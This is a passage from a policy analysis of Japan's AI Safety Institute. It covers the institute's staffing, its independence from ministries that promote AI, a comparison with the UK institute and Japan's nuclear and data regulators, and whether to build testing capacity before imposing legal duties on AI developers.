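Officials do the daily work of the AI headquarters. Senior officials from every ministry meet in a council, with a committee of division heads below it. An expert panel of 16 people from business and universities advises them. The AI policy office in the Cabinet Office serves as the secretariat, drafting the Basic Plan and coordinating the ministries.

None of these bodies tests models. The secretariat relies on AISI for technical advice, and under the April plan AISI would also help with inquiries under Article 16. Some companies have refused to answer these inquiries. In its May 2026 white paper, the LDP called for at least doubling the secretariat's staff to strengthen enforcement of the AI law. The party also wanted the government to consider merging the secretariat's work with the Digital Agency's. A merger could reduce duplication, but the Digital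 Agency is trying to spread the use of AI in government.

### Comparison with other regulators

The figures below come from different years and use different measures, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Body | Start of work | Size | Powers over companies | Position in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | February 2024 | 31 staff, some shared (April 2026) | None | Inside IPA, under METI and the Digital Agency |
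| National Cybersecurity Office | July 2025 | Budget of ¥12.8 billion (fiscal 2026) | Few of its own; infrastructure operators have had to report attacks to ministers since October 2026 | Part of the Cabinet Secretariat |
| Personal Information Protection Commission | January 2016 | About 240 staff (2026) | Can demand reports, inspect and issue orders; surcharges to start by July 2028 | Independent members, appointed with the Diet's consent |
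| Nuclear Regulation Authority | September 2012 | About 1,000 staff (since 2014) | Licenses and inspects reactors; can order changes | Independent commissioners, appointed with the Diet's consent |
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | More than 200 staff (September 2025) | None; companies give access voluntarily | Part of the science and technology ministry |

The two independent Japanese commissions have far more staff than AISI, partly because they have routine work required by law. The data commission handles thousands of leak reports a year, and the nuclear authority has to inspect plants. Neither was set up to test AI models, so moving AISI's work to the data commission, for example, would add legal powers and independence but not the missing expertise.

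The British institute shows how much a government can build without a framework law or binding duties. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracting leading experts despite paying less than industry. But they add that it relies on companies' goodwill because it can't compel them to share their models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If it criticises a company too harshly, it risks losing the access its work depends on.

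### What promotion has supplied

Promotion has clearly brought AISI money. The promise to double its staff and the order for 200 people came through the plan and the headquarters that the AI law provides for. A safety institute with no link to economic policy might have found it harder to win such support. But safety receives only a small share of the AI budget. Cabinet Office figures from December 2025 list ¥360.5 billion for building AI and ¥24 billion, including AISI's funding, for making it trustworthy.

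The money doesn't guarantee that AISI can hire the right people. A member of the working group on the Basic Plan warned that companies with higher salaries would poach the experts that others had trained, according to the Cabinet Office's April slides. The LDP wanted AISI to be able to pay more than the civil service does. Germany, which decided in June 2026 to found its own institute, has the same problem. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) argue for setting it up as a limited company, partly because of pay. Promotion may also make hiring harder, since urging every industry to adopt AI increases demand for the same engineers.

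The benefit for evaluation is smaller. Much of AISI's planned testing is meant to help companies sell reliable products. Testing whether a hospital's chatbot answers accurately in Japanese does little to show whether a model could help someone attack the power grid. But the two kinds of testing share some tools and computing facilities, so work on product quality is still useful preparation.

Promotion has also brought AISI contacts. Anthropic signed the memorandum with AISI the day its chief executive visited Takaichi, who thanked the company for cooperating on safety and said she hoped for more investment in Japan. AISI also has contacts with foreign governments. It belongs to a network of ten institutes, and in October 2026 it held its first joint technical workshop with its South Korean counterpart. Thirty people attended, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*.

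### What it has not supplied

Contacts with companies produce information only while the companies are willing to share it. In an emergency, a company that fears lawsuits or a fall in its share price may withhold information despite a friendly relationship. The LDP warned that Japan must not know less in a crisis than the United States, Europe and China, whose governments have wider powers to demand information. It therefore asked the government to consider penalties for companies that ignored requests under the AI law. Promotion revealed this problem, but fixing it requires legislation from the Diet.

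Authority over foreign firms also requires legislation, and even that may not be enough, because a developer's own government can restrict access to its models. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister confirmed that the country would keep its early access to American models after reports that the White House had restricted it, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. Japan could in principle bar a provider from its market, but that would also cut off the Japanese companies that the government has encouraged to use the provider's models, and the more successful promotion is, the more harm a ban would do.

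Promotion has probably weakened AISI's independence. According to the April paper, AISI's purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. METI's plan for the institute is meant to increase private investment in AI, and the money passes from the Cabinet Office to METI and then to IPA. AISI is also supposed to deter threats to people's lives and to national security, and its leaders may take this duty seriously. But if a test suggested that a popular model was dangerous, they would have to report it to officials who want more companies to use such models. The nuclear safety agency was in a similar position inside METI before the Fukushima accident.

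The government has been considering a larger role for the Cabinet Office in supervising and funding AISI, which would need a change in the law. This could make AISI's funding more stable but would not make it independent, because the Cabinet Office's AI policy office has the same promotional aims. The nuclear authority is a better model because its founding law generally bars staff from returning to the offices that promote nuclear power. Officials on loan to AISI, by contrast, will return to their ministries after a year or two.

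Keeping an AI safety body at a distance from an industry ministry doesn't guarantee its independence from politicians. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the American centre's staff answered to the White House, and that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

### The shortage of enforcement staff

In their June 2026 opinion, the members of the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council who wanted to modernise regulation also wrote that Japan's system for enforcing digital and AI rules was in some respects inadequate by international standards. They called for stronger sanctions and enforcement bodies, so that companies that obey the rules don't lose out to those that ignore them. These members mainly want AI to spread faster, which makes their call hard to dismiss as a regulator seeking more power.

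They also wrote that the government had not secured enough people and money. The complaint concerned officials who guide companies through existing rules and coordinate ministries, not inspectors, and they gave no staff numbers for either group. The opinion is therefore good evidence that even supporters of AI see a weakness in enforcement, but it does not show how large the shortage is.

### Capacity first, or duties first

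The main argument for building capacity first is that uninformed officials write bad rules. They may set a threshold that misses dangerous models or burdens harmless ones. Once a law is in force, they may have to ask the companies what "safe" means, as Japan's nuclear regulators did when they let operators write the justification for ignoring a loss of power. Companies may also learn to ignore a law that nobody can enforce. The April plan followed this order. AISI was to develop its ability to evaluate models and give technical help with drafting guidelines or laws where necessary.

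*Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* (Huber and McCarty, 2004), a theoretical paper, supports part of this argument. In its model, less capable officials have weaker reasons to follow the law, because their attempts to carry it out may fail anyway. Politicians in such a system also gain little from reforming it, so the weakness can persist. Postponing duties until capacity has grown is therefore risky, because it may never grow.

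Those who favor imposing duties first argue that agencies build capacity when they have work that requires it. A reporting duty gives officials real incidents to study, and a backlog of reports gives them a strong case for a larger budget. The National Cybersecurity Office's largest budget request came after the 2025 laws. Legal powers may also help agencies keep experts, who could lose interest in writing guides that companies are free to ignore.

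Gailmard and Patty (2007) give a theoretical basis for this in *Slackers and Zealots*, which models how officials decide whether to become experts. Expertise in a policy field takes effort to acquire and may be worth little in other jobs. Officials who care about policy will make the effort if the legislature gives them enough discretion to use what they learn. The model fits AI only partly, because people who can test frontier models are in great demand elsewhere. For AISI, the risk that staff will leave once they have expertise is a bigger problem than getting them to acquire it.

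The historical evidence doesn't fully support either side. Japan's nuclear regulators still lacked expertise in 2011, after more than half a century of binding rules, while the British institute acquired its expertise without any duties to enforce. Japan's new nuclear authority acquired expertise and enforcement powers together. It took over much of the old agency's staff and in 2014 absorbed a separate body of technical experts, which gave people with existing knowledge new powers and a more independent employer.

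Whether a government should build capacity before imposing a duty probably depends on the duty. A small office can receive incident reports and learn from them, so a lack of evaluators is a weak reason to delay a reporting duty. Judging whether a developer has taken adequate precautions against misuse is much harder, and a government without skilled evaluators will depend on the developer's own account. Japan's draft contains both duties, and AISI's staff shortage is a greater problem for the safety duty than for the reporting duty.

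### Years against months

In some of the earlier Japanese cases, such as space, the state had time to move slowly. It has less time with frontier models. The British AI Security Institute compared the cyber abilities of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which companies keep under their own control. Recent open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

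A dangerous ability that appears in one company's product may therefore spread to models that anyone can run in only about half a year. After that, a regulator's order to the original company does much less good. AISI does not plan to reach 100 people until fiscal 2028, and dangerous abilities could spread this way several times before then.

Japan's government can revise its AI plans quickly, but its legal procedures are slower. The government redrafted the Basic Plan about six months after adopting it because AI had advanced so fast, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, and the cabinet approved the new version on 14 July 2026. The council members complained that AI improves within months or even days, while checking whether a new service is legal can take years. Even Japan's "regulatory sandbox", a scheme for trying out new technology under relaxed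 rules, takes about eight months on average from a company's first inquiry to approval of the trial.

Both sides can use this in their favour. If models change every few months, detailed rules will soon be out of date, and skilled evaluators who can adapt their tests may be worth more than a precise statute. But if the government waits until its evaluators have caught up, it may wait indefinitely, because the models they need to understand will keep changing. The LDP's white paper rejects the usual practice of legislating only after a serious accident. For AI, the case for legislating earlier is strongest for powers that don't depend on the details of any one model, such as the power to demand information. Officials can use such a power on next year's models without a new law, while a threshold based on today's models may soon need revision.

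Japan's legal duties on AI may take effect before the government has the capacity to enforce them, whatever the aim of the April plan. If the Diet passes the AI bill in 2027 and the duties take effect within a year, officials will have to start enforcing them before AISI is due to reach even half the size the prime minister ordered.
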